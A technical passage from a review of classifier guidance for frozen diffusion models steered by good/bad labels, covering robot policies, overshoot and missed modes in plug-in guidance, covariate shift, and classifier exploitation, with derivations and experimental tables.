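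The weights show which chunks help predict the outcome, but those chunks may not have caused it. If a robot drops a cup, for example, its movements after the cup has fallen predict failure perfectly, though the mistake came earlier. A classifier trained on such labels could steer the robot away from movements that didn't cause the failure.

The guidance has two terms, one that pulls towards chunks relevant to success and one that pushes away from chunks relevant to failure. Wang and colleagues found that the push away from failure should be much stronger. They argue that failures can happen at almost any point, while success depends on a few specific movements, such as the final grasp, so a strong pull towards success would impose those movements at the wrong moments.

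Pushing away from a bad label follows a different rule from the one used for images. With only two labels, moving against the gradient of log(1 − r) gives a push of r · ∇f, where f is the classifier's logit, instead of (1 − r) · ∇f. This push is weakest when the classifier is most certain of failure, where correction seems most urgent, and it keeps acting on samples that are already good. With three labels, the formula is longer, but the push away from failure still fades as the predicted probability of failure approaches 1.

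The classifier learned from chunks of recorded runs, but it is applied directly to noisy movements, without the noise level as an input. Yoon and colleagues found that this arrangement worked poorly for images, but Wang and colleagues report consistent improvements across a range of simulated manipulation tasks. The mismatch may be less harmful for a short list of motor commands because it has far fewer values than an image. Wang and colleagues also found that guiding every other step worked almost as well as guiding every step.

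Other methods of steering robots use human judgements other than good/bad labels on single samples. In *DynaGuide* (2025), the user supplies pictures of desired and undesired outcomes. A separate dynamics model predicts where the robot's planned movements will lead, and the guidance term pulls that prediction towards the desired pictures and away from the undesired ones. To change the goal, the user supplies new pictures and doesn't need a new classifier.

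*PrefPI* (2026) uses relative preferences, in which a person compares runs instead of accepting or rejecting each one. It steers with classifier-free guidance, and its idealised target for a whole run τ is

p_ω(τ) ∝ p(τ) · ( p(τ | preferred) / p(τ) )^ω

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is the probability that the run counts as preferred, divided by a constant, so the target has the same form as p(x) · r(x)^ω. This approach needs no separate classifier, but the policy needs a branch conditioned on the preferences, which makes it unsuitable for a model whose weights must stay frozen.

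## Errors that remain when the classifier is right

The experiments with images, structures and robots counted failures in finished samples. These counts don't show where guidance went wrong. An error can enter when human labels train the classifier, when the classifier supplies a gradient, when the sampler turns that gradient into an approximate guidance term, or when many of these terms together shape the final samples.

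| Link | What can go wrong | Name of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| From verdicts to classifier | The classifier's output is wrong on samples unlike the labelled ones | Off-distribution error |
| From classifier to gradient | The gradient leads to changes that raise the output but would not win a person's approval | Classifier exploitation |
| From gradient to guidance term | The sampler uses one estimate of the outcome in place of an average over all possible outcomes | Overshoot, missed modes |
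| From guidance term to samples | Stronger guidance improves the classifier's score while human judgements get worse | Over-optimisation |

Over-optimisation is a result that any of the other failures can contribute to. Papers use "reward hacking" for several of these failures. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) uses the term for images full of high-frequency noise that the reward model wrongly scores highly. *MIRA* (2025) uses it for garish, oversaturated images that score highly, and Dandapanthula and Boffi use it for an error that occurs even with a perfect reward. It matters which failure is meant, because more labels can correct a classifier but not a faulty approximation in the sampler.

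### Overshoot in the simplest case

Suppose that the classifier is right about every clean sample. Dandapanthula and Boffi study what guidance does then, for targets of the form

p(x) · e^(ω · R(x)) / Z

where R is any reward. Setting R = log r gives the strengthened target p(x) · r(x)^ω. Exact guidance is the gradient of log E[ e^(ω · R(x_0)) | x_t ], which contains an average that samplers can rarely compute. The plug-in estimate draws k possible clean samples, averages e^(ω · R) over them, and takes the gradient of the logarithm. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, explain why the result is biased: the average of a few draws is right on average, but its logarithm is not.

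The bias has an exact formula when the base distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and variance v, and the reward is R(x) = −(x − a)². In terms of verdicts, people always accept a sample at a and accept others less often the further they lie from it. The clean samples compatible with x_t then also form a bell curve. Its mean is the denoised estimate x̂_0, and its variance is

w_t = v · (1 − α_t) / (α_t · v + 1 − α_t)

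Let c_t be the derivative of x̂_0 with respect to x_t. Working out the average gives

exact guidance = −2ω · c_t · (x̂_0 − a) / (1 + 2ω · w_t)

With a single draw, the logarithm cancels the exponential, leaving the gradient of −ω · (draw − a)². The draw equals x̂_0 plus noise that doesn't depend on x_t, so the average of this gradient over many draws is

one-draw guidance = −2ω · c_t · (x̂_0 − a)

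This is also the gradient of ω · R(x̂_0), so in this case one random draw gives the same guidance term on average as the denoised estimate. The result therefore applies directly to the forward guidance that Yoon and colleagues use. The random draw and the denoised estimate generally give different terms for other rewards or a base distribution with several modes.

The one-draw term lacks the divisor 1 + 2ω · w_t. Exact guidance pushes less while the outcome is uncertain, because some possible outcomes already lie near a and the sampler only needs to make them more likely. The approximation treats the average outcome as certain and pushes it towards a. If ω · v = 1, the push is about three times too strong at the start, when w_t is close to v, and becomes correct only at the end.

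In the exact target, the mean moves a fraction 2ωv / (1 + 2ωv) of the way from μ to a, and the variance is v / (1 + 2ωv). For a deterministic sampler with one-draw guidance, Dandapanthula and Boffi derive

fraction moved = √(π · ωv) · e^(−ωv) · erfi(√(ωv))

variance = v · e^(−2ωv)

where erfi is the imaginary error function, with erfi(1) = 1.65. At ωv = 1, the mean should move 0.67 of the way to the optimum but moves 1.08, which takes it past a. The variance should shrink to 0.33 of its original value but shrinks to 0.14.

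The corresponding equations for a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step give a smaller error. The mean moves a fraction 1 − e^(−2ωv) of the way to a, so it never passes a, but it still moves too far.

| ωv | Quantity | Exact target | One-draw guidance, deterministic | One-draw guidance, with fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Fraction moved by the mean | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | Remaining share of variance | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
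| 1 | Fraction moved by the mean | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| 1 | Remaining share of variance | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Fraction moved by the mean | 0.89 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Remaining share of variance | 0.11 | 0.0003 | 0.06 |

Overshoot can look like success because it can raise the acceptance rate. With μ = 0, v = 1, a = 3 and ω = 1, people would accept about 3% of base samples, 43% of samples from the exact target and 85% of those from the deterministic guided sampler. Neither classifier scores nor human ratings would reveal a problem, but the guided samples lose variety and resemblance to the base distribution. They cluster around 3.23, a value that fewer than one in a thousand base samples exceed.

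Lowering ω can't correct both errors at once. In this example, ω = 0.44 would correct the mean but leave the variance at 0.41 instead of 0.33, while ω = 0.55 would correct the variance but move the mean too far, 0.77 of the way. In several dimensions, the formulas apply separately to each principal direction of the base distribution, so overshoot is worst for the features that vary most.

Using more draws reduces the error only slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using k draws instead of one can shift the finished samples by at most a constant times √(log k). This is because the most extreme of k draws from a bell curve typically lies no more than about √(2 · log k) standard deviations from the mean, so a small set rarely includes the distant outcomes that matter most to the exact average. Going from 8 draws to 64 raises the bound by only 41%. Since the error in the mean grows in proportion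 to the distance between μ and a, correcting it for a distant optimum can take exponentially many draws.

Takakura and colleagues point out that the bias disappears when the base distribution is Gaussian and the reward is linear. Uncertainty about the outcome then adds the same amount to the logarithm at every x_t, so it doesn't affect the gradient.

### A guidance strength that changes during sampling

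For a single bell curve with the same variance in every direction, the missing divisor suggests its own remedy. Dandapanthula and Boffi replace the constant ω with

ω_t = ω / (1 + 2ω · w_t)

This schedule, which they call reward damping, starts low and rises to ω as the outcome becomes certain. It recovers the exact guidance in this case without extra computation, and it fits Ye and colleagues' preference for guidance strengths that grow during sampling. *ATLAS* (2026), a sampler for amorphous materials, similarly reduces the exact guidance to a one-dimensional integral when the reward is a bell curve in a quantity that depends linearly on the sample.

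Real images don't follow a single bell curve, and nobody knows the right value of v for them, so Dandapanthula and Boffi tune it. With a good/bad classifier, tuning would need new evidence about how varied the samples are, because tuning on the acceptance rate alone would favor overshoot. In two-dimensional tests with a two-peaked reward, damping only partly corrected the bunching.

Evaluating the reward at a different single outcome doesn't remove the problem either. Flow map reward guidance, a related method, uses the point where the unguided deterministic sampler would finish. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that the mean of its samples never passes the optimum, but their variance still shrinks exponentially as ω grows. Damping can't correct this method even for a single bell curve, because two parts of its guidance term would need different damping factors.

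### Missed modes

Overshoot occurs within one cluster of samples. When there are several clusters, guidance must also change how often the sampler ends in each. This matters most for good/bad labels. If a watermark is either present or absent, for example, removing it means moving probability from one cluster to another.

Dandapanthula and Boffi consider a base distribution with two equal bell-shaped modes, one on each side of zero. The reward is a step function, 0 for positive samples and −S for negative ones. In the exact target, a fraction 1 / (1 + e^(−ωS)) of samples lie in the positive mode. If people accept positive samples with probability 0.9 and negative ones with probability 0.1, then S = log 9, and this fraction is 90% at ω = 1.

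Plug-in guidance leaves the share at 50%, however large S, ω or the number of draws. The gradient of the step is zero except at the jump, and practically no draw lands exactly there. The true probability of a good outcome does change smoothly with x_t, but only because shifting x_t carries some draws across the jump, and the gradients of individual draws omit these crossings.

Choosing among finished samples needs no gradient. If the sampler runs n times and keeps the result with the highest reward, it fails only when all n runs end in the bad mode. The share in the good mode is therefore

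1 − 2^(−n)

In a test with modes at −5 and +5, guidance alone reached the good mode in 50.2% of runs. Dandapanthula and Boffi then formed 1,000 groups of runs:

| Runs to choose from | Predicted share in the good mode | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

However, best-of-n does not sample from the exact target. When 90% of the target's samples are good, the best of three runs gives 87.5% and the best of four gives 93.8%. Larger values of n remove samples that the target includes.

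Guidance can also miss modes when the reward is smooth, because draws made late in sampling mostly stay in the mode where the sample already is. Exact guidance gives a distant mode an influence that grows exponentially with its reward, while the one-draw estimate gives it almost none. Dandapanthula and Boffi showed this with a model that generates points on 18 squares of a checkerboard and a smooth reward that peaks at one location. The total variance of the samples was 0.46 under the exact target, 1.93 with one draw and 1.40 with eight, because too many guided samples stayed on squares far from the peak. Overall variance can therefore be too high even when guidance bunches the samples too tightly within each mode.

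### From a step to a trained classifier

The gradient of the sigmoid at the end of a trained classifier is not exactly zero. The classifier's output in the gap between modes determines whether that gradient is large enough to move samples from one mode to another.

In the toy case with clean samples at −1 and +1, the result can depend heavily on the classifier's values in the gap between them, which the labels don't cover but the denoised estimate passes through. Suppose again that people accept +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, so the exact target has 90% of its samples at +1. A step from 0.1 to 0.9 and a sigmoid through the same two values fit the labels equally well and differ only in the gap. With a deterministic sampler and guidance through the denoised estimate at ω = 1, the step leaves 50% of the runs at +1, while the sigmoid brings about 94% there.

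In practice, a very confident classifier can come close to a step function. *Entropy-driven Sampling and Training Scheme for Conditional Diffusion Generation* (2022) tracked the gradient of an image-class classifier over 5,000 generated images. In almost every one, the gradient faded early, while the image still lacked details of the requested class.

A noise-aware classifier avoids the problem of the step because it learns a smooth probability even when the underlying rule is a hard yes or no. Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, trained such networks on pass/fail labels that a program assigned to clean images. For a strict version of a rule requiring a certain share of red pixels, guidance at ω = 2 raised the pass rate from 1.7% to between 95.5% and 99.0%. The networks learned from whole datasets with tens of thousands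 of labels, so the result doesn't show how well guidance would work with a few dozen human labels.

Jaiswal and Farooque compared the learned gradients for images of the digit 3 with reference gradients, which they obtained by finishing noisy images many times. At the noisier levels, the average cosine between the two was only 0.47 to 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. Guidance still produced the right digit about 95% of the time.

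Their results also reveal an error that the pass rate conceals. For a hard rule, r is always 0 or 1, so r^ω equals r and the target is the same at every strength. On the milder red-pixel rule, the outputs nevertheless changed with ω:

| Method | Samples that pass | FID against real images that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 100% | 48.4 |
| Guidance, ω = 2 | 97.2% | 48.8 |
| Guidance, ω = 5 | 100% | 58.2 |
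| Guidance, ω = 15 | 100% | 93.1 |

The same program defined the rule and checked the results, so the images that passed do satisfy the rule. The worsening FID shows that strong guidance moved the images away from the target distribution. Overshoot would have this effect, but errors in the learned gradient may also have contributed.

The size of the guidance step matters as well as its direction. Exact guidance equals the gradient of r_t divided by r_t, which tends to make it stronger for samples that are likely to fail. Many samplers instead rescale the gradient to a fixed length for numerical stability. Jaiswal and Farooque gave every sample the same step size at each noise level, while keeping the direction and the average step size unchanged. The share of passing samples fell by 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points across two rules and three separately trained classifiers, with almost no change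 in FID. Restoring a factor of 1/r_t recovered between 35% and 69% of the loss.

Another option is to estimate the guidance with REINFORCE, which does not differentiate the reward. It multiplies the reward of each draw by the gradient of the draw's log probability, so a step function still provides a signal. However, Takakura and colleagues found that it has a large bias even for a bell-shaped base distribution and a straight-line reward, where the plug-in estimate has none. Their own method follows the gradient of the average reward rather than of its logarithm. This removes the bias, but the method then aims to improve the reward at each step instead of sampling an exact target. With a good/bad verdict as the reward, it would also omit the division by r_t that Jaiswal and Farooque found valuable.

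### Experiments with FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi also tested their ideas on FLUX.1, a text-to-image generator with 12 billion parameters. One reward measured how blue an image was. Plain guidance turned a picture of an artist by candlelight into a flat blue image without the artist or the candles. Damping kept both, and the image was still very blue. Another reward measured the brightness of one circular area, and plain guidance brightened that area by removing a welder from the scene. With ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, plain guidance failed to produce the requested split scene with a miner above and below ground.

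The blueness and brightness rewards are correct by definition, so a mistaken classifier can't explain those failures. But the evidence is largely qualitative, with only four images per setting and a strength chosen separately for each prompt. Nobody can draw exact samples from the target for FLUX.1, and at a high enough ω even the exact target might favour blue images with no artist in them.

The settings also make it hard to tell whether the changing schedule itself helped. Most damped runs used ω = 100 and a tuned variance of 0.01, which keeps ω_t between 33 and 36 until about three quarters of the way through generation. Guidance acted on only five of the 28 steps, apparently early ones. If so, damping worked much like a constant strength of about a third of ω. The sampler also rescaled the gradient to unit length, which discards the differences in size that exact guidance requires.

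Numerical results for FLUX.1 come from a prompt for a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". The reward came from a vision-language model, which estimated the probability that the sign was clearly readable. Dandapanthula and Boffi generated 20 images per method and report the average probability:

| Method | Single image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
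| Plain guidance | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Guidance with eight draws | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Damped guidance | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Choosing the best of several images helped every method. With the best of 16, unguided generation did practically as well as any form of guidance, and the differences between methods were smaller than the margins of error. For single images, plain guidance lowered the reward it was meant to increase. Overshoot alone doesn't explain this, because in the simple case it would make the reward too high. The eight-draw runs used half the strength of plain guidance, so their advantage may not come from the extra draws. The same model supplied the reward and the scores, so the table can't show whether people would have found the signs more readable.

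### When exact steering is intractable

A better approximation can't always remove the error. In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) assume a perfect score and a perfectly known reward, and ask when a fast algorithm exists for sampling from p(x) · e^(R(x)) / Z.

For a linear reward, R(x) = b · x, a fast algorithm exists. The steered score is

b / √α_t + score( x_t + b · (1 − α_t) / √α_t )

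so the sampler only has to evaluate the frozen network at a shifted input and add a constant. Moitra and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for rewards that grow with the square of a few linear features of the sample.

If the reward falls with the square of a single feature, sampling from the steered distribution can become intractable. The proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of d whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Let each clean sample be a list of d values, each −1 or +1 with equal probability, which assigns every number to a group. The score of this base distribution is easy to compute. Let the reward be −(d + 5) times the squared difference between the two sums. If an equal split exists, the steered distribution puts at least 200/201 of its probability on equal splits, so a fast sampler that came close to this distribution would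 find one more than 90% of the time. Because the partition problem is NP-hard, such a sampler would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

This reward has the same form as −(x − a)², and a simple formula handles such rewards when the base distribution is a bell curve. The difficulty comes from a base distribution with 2^d separate modes, only a few of which may be good. The result is about the worst case. The proof needs extremely large coefficients, and Moitra and colleagues don't rule out an algorithm whose running time grows moderately with coefficient size. The result also doesn't matter when people would accept most samples, because rejection sampling is then exact and fast.

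*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) extends the fast algorithms to any sufficiently smooth convex reward that depends on only a few linear features. It also shows that concave rewards, including the hard case above, become tractable when closeness to the base model is measured by Wasserstein distance instead of KL divergence. Using KL divergence leads to reweighting, whereas Wasserstein distance measures how far samples must move, so the best solution shifts each sample towards a higher reward.

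In the paper's example, the base model has two equal modes at −2 and +2, and the reward peaks at +2. Reweighting leaves about 11% of samples in the left mode. The Wasserstein solution moves every sample halfway towards +2, so one that started at −2 ends at 0, where the base model produces almost nothing. This target makes the computation easier but no longer guarantees that the frozen model could plausibly have produced each steered sample.

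## Wrong verdicts on samples unlike the labelled ones

Overshoot and missed modes occur even when the classifier judges every sample correctly, but a classifier trained on a few dozen labels will misjudge some. Its outputs are reliable only on samples similar to the ones people labelled. Its mistakes on other samples are called off-distribution errors, and they have two sources.

One is drift, in which guidance moves samples away from the base samples that people labelled, and further away as ω grows. Drift affects both noise-aware and clean-sample classifiers. In the earlier example of overshoot, the guided samples clustered around 3.23. A set of 60 labelled base samples would contain a value that high only about 4% of the time, so the classifier would have to extrapolate.

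The other source is the blur of denoised estimates at high noise, which affects only classifiers trained on clean samples. In the toy case with clean samples at −1 and +1, about 95% of denoised estimates lie between −0.2 and +0.2 when α_t is 0.01. This blur is present from the first step, before guidance has changed the sample.

According to *Stein Diffusion Guidance* (2025), reward models often give scores that are too high outside their training data. During guidance, these errors do more harm than scores that are too low, because guidance moves samples towards high scores.

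### Covariate shift

*Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (Oertell, Sun and colleagues, 2025) analyses drift as covariate shift, in which a model's inputs in use differ from those in training but the correct answer for each input stays the same. A noise-aware classifier is trained on noised base samples, but the sampler applies it to noisy samples that the classifier's guidance has already moved.

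Oertell and colleagues point out that if guidance targets p(x) · e^(ω · R(x)) / Z, with rewards R between −R_max and 0, some samples can be up to e^(ω · R_max) times as common as in training. If R = log r and the lowest value of r is 0.1, this factor is 10 at ω = 1 and 100,000 at ω = 5.

The worst case requires nearly all base samples to be bad. In the earlier example with 12% flawed samples, the factor is at most 1.92 even at ω = 5, so if the sampler reached its target exactly, the classifier's average error on guided samples would be at most 1.92 times its average error on base samples. When faults are rare, serious drift must therefore come mainly from the sampler missing its target, either because it overshoots or because the classifier makes mistakes. With only 60 labels, though, the average error on base samples may already be large.

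### Training on half-guided samples

To reduce covariate shift, Oertell and colleagues adapt DAgger, an algorithm from 2011 for learning by imitation, in which a learner gathers training data from the situations that its own behaviour leads to. Their version, SLCD, works in rounds:

1. Pick a random noise level t, start from pure noise, and run the sampler down to x_t with guidance from the current classifier.
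2. Switch off the guidance and let the frozen sampler finish the sample.
3. Compute the reward of the finished sample and store it with x_t and t.
4. After a batch of such runs, retrain the classifier on the data from all rounds and return to step 1.

The final sampler uses the classifier from whichever round does best on validation.

Step 2 must run without guidance because r_t(x_t) is the chance that people accept a sample when the frozen sampler finishes it. In the toy case, with x_t = 0.2, α_t = 0.36 and acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the correct r_t is 0.57. If accurate guidance at ω = 1 steered the rest of the run, people would accept 84% of the results. A classifier trained on those results would estimate r_t as 0.84, and its guidance term would be 0.12 instead of 0.63.

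The same bias arises when a noise-aware classifier learns from finished guided samples with fresh noise added, as in Yoon and colleagues' repeated labelling rounds on the fish task. A clean-sample classifier avoids it, because a person's verdict on a finished image doesn't depend on how the sampler made it.

Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, gives a general formula for this bias. If the training samples follow a distribution q instead of the base distribution p, the error in the gradient of r_t is

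√α_t / (1 − α_t) · (Cov_q − Cov_p)[ x_0, r(x_0) | x_t ]

Each covariance measures how acceptance varies with the clean sample among those compatible with x_t. At low noise, x_t nearly determines the clean sample, so the difference vanishes for smooth rewards. The composition of the training set matters most at high noise, where x_t barely constrains the clean sample. If 90% of the toy training samples were +1, the classifier would output 0.82 at pure noise, where the correct value is 0.5.

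SLCD also changes what the network predicts. Instead of one probability, it outputs a histogram of the rewards that the finished sample might receive. If h_i is the predicted probability of reward R_i, the guidance term is

∇ log Σ h_i · e^(ω · R_i)

With R = log r, the sum estimates the average of r(x_0)^ω, so this rule, unlike the usual one, targets the strengthened distribution exactly. A single good/bad label isn't enough to build this histogram, because it records only whether one person accepted the sample, not how likely people are to accept it. Using SLCD in full would require several verdicts per sample, or a classifier for clean samples to supply the rewards.

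### What the guarantee assumes

Oertell and colleagues prove that at least one round produces a classifier for which, on average over training runs,

KL(guided ‖ target) ≤ ε_T + ½ · T · G² · L² · γ_N

Here T is the length of the noising process, G is the largest noise coefficient, and N is the number of rounds. The proof takes the diffusion model's score as exact and makes four further assumptions:

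- The network can represent the true distribution of rewards at every x_t.
- Over N rounds, its average loss exceeds that of the best single model in hindsight by at most γ_N, which shrinks to zero as N grows.
- The starting noise is close to the noised target, with a KL divergence of at most ε_T.
- An accurate prediction implies an accurate gradient, with the gradient's error at most L times the prediction's error.

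For typical learning procedures γ_N shrinks like 1/√N, so halving that part of the bound takes four times as many rounds.

The assumption about gradients is the most doubtful for a small classifier. Oertell and colleagues show that smoothness conditions can replace it, but the resulting bounds contain the factor e^(4ω · R_max). If the lowest r is 0.1, this factor is 10,000 at ω = 1 and 10^20 at ω = 5. The theorem explains why collecting data along guided runs is the right approach, but it can't usefully estimate how many labels a person would need.

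### Results with automatic rewards

Oertell and colleagues tested SLCD on two image tasks with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two tasks with DNA and RNA sequences. The table shows median rewards, where higher is better. SVDD-PM, the strongest competing method, scores several candidates at every step and keeps the best.

| Task | No guidance | Best of N | DPS | SVDD-PM | SLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
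| Small image files (negative file size) | −101.4 | −71.2 | −60.1 | −51.1 | −13.6 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.62 | 6.11 | 5.61 | 6.14 | 6.31 |
| DNA enhancers | 0.12 | 1.81 | 3.78 | 5.35 | 7.40 |
| RNA sequences | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 1.21 | 1.31 |

Generating an image took 6.06 seconds with SLCD and 5.99 seconds without guidance. SLCD also had a lower FID than the SVDD methods at the same reward, so its images stayed closer to those of the base model.

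The reward rose over the first few rounds, and Oertell and colleagues take this as evidence that the rounds reduce covariate shift. But each round also added training data, which could also explain the rise. Yoon and colleagues had ruled out that explanation in their fish experiment.

SLCD needed far more than a few dozen evaluations. The file-size task used 1,400 images in each of four rounds, and the aesthetic task used about 20,300 images in total over eight rounds. At one image per second, a person would need about an hour and a half to label the images for the file-size task and more than five and a half hours for the aesthetic task.

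No person judged these samples. The file-size reward is correct by definition, but the aesthetic score comes from a network trained on human ratings. SLCD trains its own classifier to predict that network's output at every noise level, so the classifier also learns any errors the network makes on unusual images. If a small classifier trained on human labels supplied the rewards instead, its errors would be passed on in the same way.

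### Falling back to uncertainty

A different remedy is to make the classifier cautious where it has no labels. Klarner, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Guided Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Molecular and Protein Design*, do this with unlabelled examples, which they call the context set. Their guidance model predicts a numerical property and a variance that expresses its uncertainty. During training they add a penalty for each batch of context examples:

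(f − m)ᵀ · K⁻¹ · (f − m)

Here f contains the model's predictions for the batch, and m is the average label in the training data. K measures how similar the examples are, using the features of a network with random weights. The penalty grows when predictions move away from the average label or when similar examples receive very different predictions. A matching penalty pushes the predicted variance towards a high value.

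The prediction is therefore nearly flat far from the labelled data, so its gradient is small and barely steers the frozen sampler. In the experiments on molecules and materials, the guidance term uses only the predicted property, not its variance, so the protection comes from the flat prediction.

For small molecules, Klarner and colleagues scored 250,000 compounds by a mix of simulated binding to a protein, ease of synthesis and resemblance to drugs. They trained on the worse half, then used the guided sampler to try to generate molecules better than any in that half. The context set contained another 500,000 compounds. For three of the five proteins tested, the table gives the binding scores of the top 5% of new, drug-like molecules, scaled so that 1 is the best score in the held-out better half. The baseline is weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights.

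| Training of the guidance model | PARP1 | FA7 | 5HT1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Full context set | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Random 10% of the context set | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Random 1% | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| The 10% most similar to the labelled data | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| The 10% least similar | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Context examples helped most when they lay just outside the labelled data. Three other methods that use unlabelled data reached at most 0.40 on PARP1.

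The results for materials and proteins are similar. For ring-shaped hydrocarbons, context guidance achieved better electronic properties in a held-out cluster than standard training did, though stronger guidance reduced variety. For antibody sequences, standard methods did well close to the training data, but further away context guidance achieved better properties at the same naturalness, a measure of how plausible a sequence is as a protein.

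These experiments don't show that the method works with few labels. The molecule model learned from 125,000 labelled compounds, so its labels were plentiful but one-sided. Klarner and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty using labels from the better half, the region that guidance was meant to reach. The baselines had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but someone with 60 labelled images has no such labels for tuning. They can still use the frozen sampler to generate any number of unlabelled images.

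Later work on proteins uses uncertainty to decide what to label next. In *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization*, Yang, Chu and colleagues (2025) steer diffusion models with only hundreds of labelled sequences, since laboratories can typically measure 100 to 1,000 per round. They train several predictors and use the differences between them to explore, much like Thompson sampling, which acts each time on one randomly drawn predictor. For the two proteins studied, this kind of guidance steered better than fine-tuning language models and took less computation. But the tests used a model trained on thousands of real measurements in place of a laboratory, so they can't reveal errors that this model shares with the predictors.

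*Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning-Guided Diffusion Models for 3D De Novo Molecular Design* (2025) uses uncertainty estimates to fine-tune the generator instead of steering a frozen one. Its predictors were well calibrated on several datasets of existing molecules, but they may not be well calibrated on the new molecules that optimisation produces.

### Keeping intermediate samples close to real data

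If guidance kept noisy samples and denoised estimates realistic, the classifier would have to extrapolate less. Lee and Lee, whose experiments favoured networks that predict the clean image over those that predict the noise, also tested networks that predict the velocity, the clean image minus the noise. In their models, a noisy sample is a share s of clean image and a share 1 − s of noise. A prediction error of size e then changes the denoised estimate by

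- e · (1 − s) / s if the network predicts noise;
- e · (1 − s) if it predicts velocity;
- e if it predicts the clean image.

At s = 0.1 the factors are 9, 0.9 and 1. In the 512-dimensional test with two crossing lines, 93.3% of points stayed near the lines with clean-image prediction, but only 21.5% did with velocity prediction. The factors alone can't explain this gap, since they imply that velocity prediction should do at least as well, so the size of the error e must matter too. Lee and Lee argue that a network makes smaller errors when it predicts clean data, because the clean data vary along a line while noise fills all 512 dimensions.

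Two models in their bird experiments have the same architecture and size and both work on compressed codes, which avoids some of the differences noted earlier, but one predicts velocity and the other predicts noise. At equal classifier accuracy, FID against real images of the target species was 34.7 for the velocity model and 38.1 for the noise model. Among models that work on pixels, the velocity model's FID improved from 44.1 without guidance to 36.2, then worsened to 47.7 under strong guidance. The clean-image model's FID kept improving as guidance grew stronger, reaching 30.6.

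When Lee and Lee steered images towards a painting style at the strongest setting, a separate classifier identified the original object in only 1.5% of the noise model's pictures, down from 89% without guidance. When the clean-image model matched the style about as closely, the classifier still identified the object in 49.5% of its pictures. Lee and Lee call a failure graceful if guidance misses its goal but leaves a realistic image. With good/bad labels, such a failure is easy to repair by sampling again.

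However, changing the prediction target can't remove the blur, because even a perfect clean-image network outputs the average of the possible images. Someone correcting a frozen model also can't choose its target.

Kim's method works with an existing generator and reduces the uncertainty about the outcome. It takes a trial step to a less noisy state, evaluates a noise-aware reward model there, and backpropagates the gradient through the diffusion network to the current sample. Two automatic measures of image preference were highest when the trial state had 60–80% of the current noise level. A longer step brings back the errors of the denoised estimate, while a shorter one leaves the errors that a reward model makes at high noise.

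Drift affects the diffusion network as well as the classifier. Park, Jung and colleagues (2025) explain in *Temporal Alignment Guidance* that the network's score is unreliable at noisy samples that rarely occurred in its training, and that these errors build up from step to step. They train a small network to recognise the noise level of a sample and use its gradient to push x_t back towards samples typical of level t. In a test with artificial disturbances at every step, this lowered FID from 193.6 to 120.9 for mild disturbances, but only from 410.1 to 361.2 for strong ones. The extra network was also trained on ordinary noisy samples, so it probably becomes less reliable as drift increases. It also checks only whether a sample looks right for its noise level, so it could miss a fault that nobody has labelled.

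### What new labels and ensembles miss

Labelling guided samples corrects the classifier only in regions the sampler has already visited. Oertell and colleagues present the ability to change ω after training as an advantage. The histogram formula allows this, but a much higher ω may lead to noisy samples that no training round included. Changing the prompt or the number of steps could do the same. New labels are therefore most informative when they come from the settings the sampler will finally use.

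Even at fixed settings, a small batch can miss a new fault. If guidance creates a fault in 2% of images, a batch of 60 has a 30% chance of containing no example of it. This limits the labelling rounds of Yoon and colleagues and of Kim, Park and Kim, because their classifiers can learn only from faults that appear in the labelled images.

An ensemble reveals an error only where its members disagree, and networks with the same design and similar training data often extrapolate in the same way. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that an unfamiliar sample is good. The five classifiers of Yoon and colleagues were even all trained on the same bad examples. In the molecule experiments of Klarner and colleagues, ensembles of five were among the best methods when test molecules resembled the training data, but they didn't solve the problem of generating molecules better than those in the training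 data.

Falling back to a flat prediction doesn't depend on disagreement, but it also removes useful guidance. If a watermark appears on an unfamiliar kind of building, a flat prediction gives the sampler no direction in which to remove it, so the watermark stays. Labelling a few such buildings would provide that direction.

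## Right verdicts with misleading gradients: classifier exploitation

More labels improve a classifier's verdicts, but guidance uses the gradient of the classifier's output, which measures how the output would change if the sample changed slightly. The training loss depends only on the predicted probabilities, so a classifier can have an almost perfect loss and still steer badly.

The toy case shows how. At x_t = 0.2 and α_t = 0.36, with acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the correct probability r_t is 0.574 and the correct push is 0.631. Now add a small, fast ripple to the correct function:

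r̂_t(x) = r_t(x) · (1 + 0.001 · sin(1000x))

The output changes by at most a tenth of a percent. The gradient of its logarithm, however, gains a term of about

0.001 · 1000 · cos(1000x) = cos(1000x)

which swings between −1 and +1 and back every 0.006. Near x_t = 0.2 the push therefore varies between −0.37 and 1.63, and at about 28% of positions it points the wrong way. The average cross-entropy rises from 0.682 by only 0.0000003, so it would take around three million labels to tell the two functions apart by their loss.

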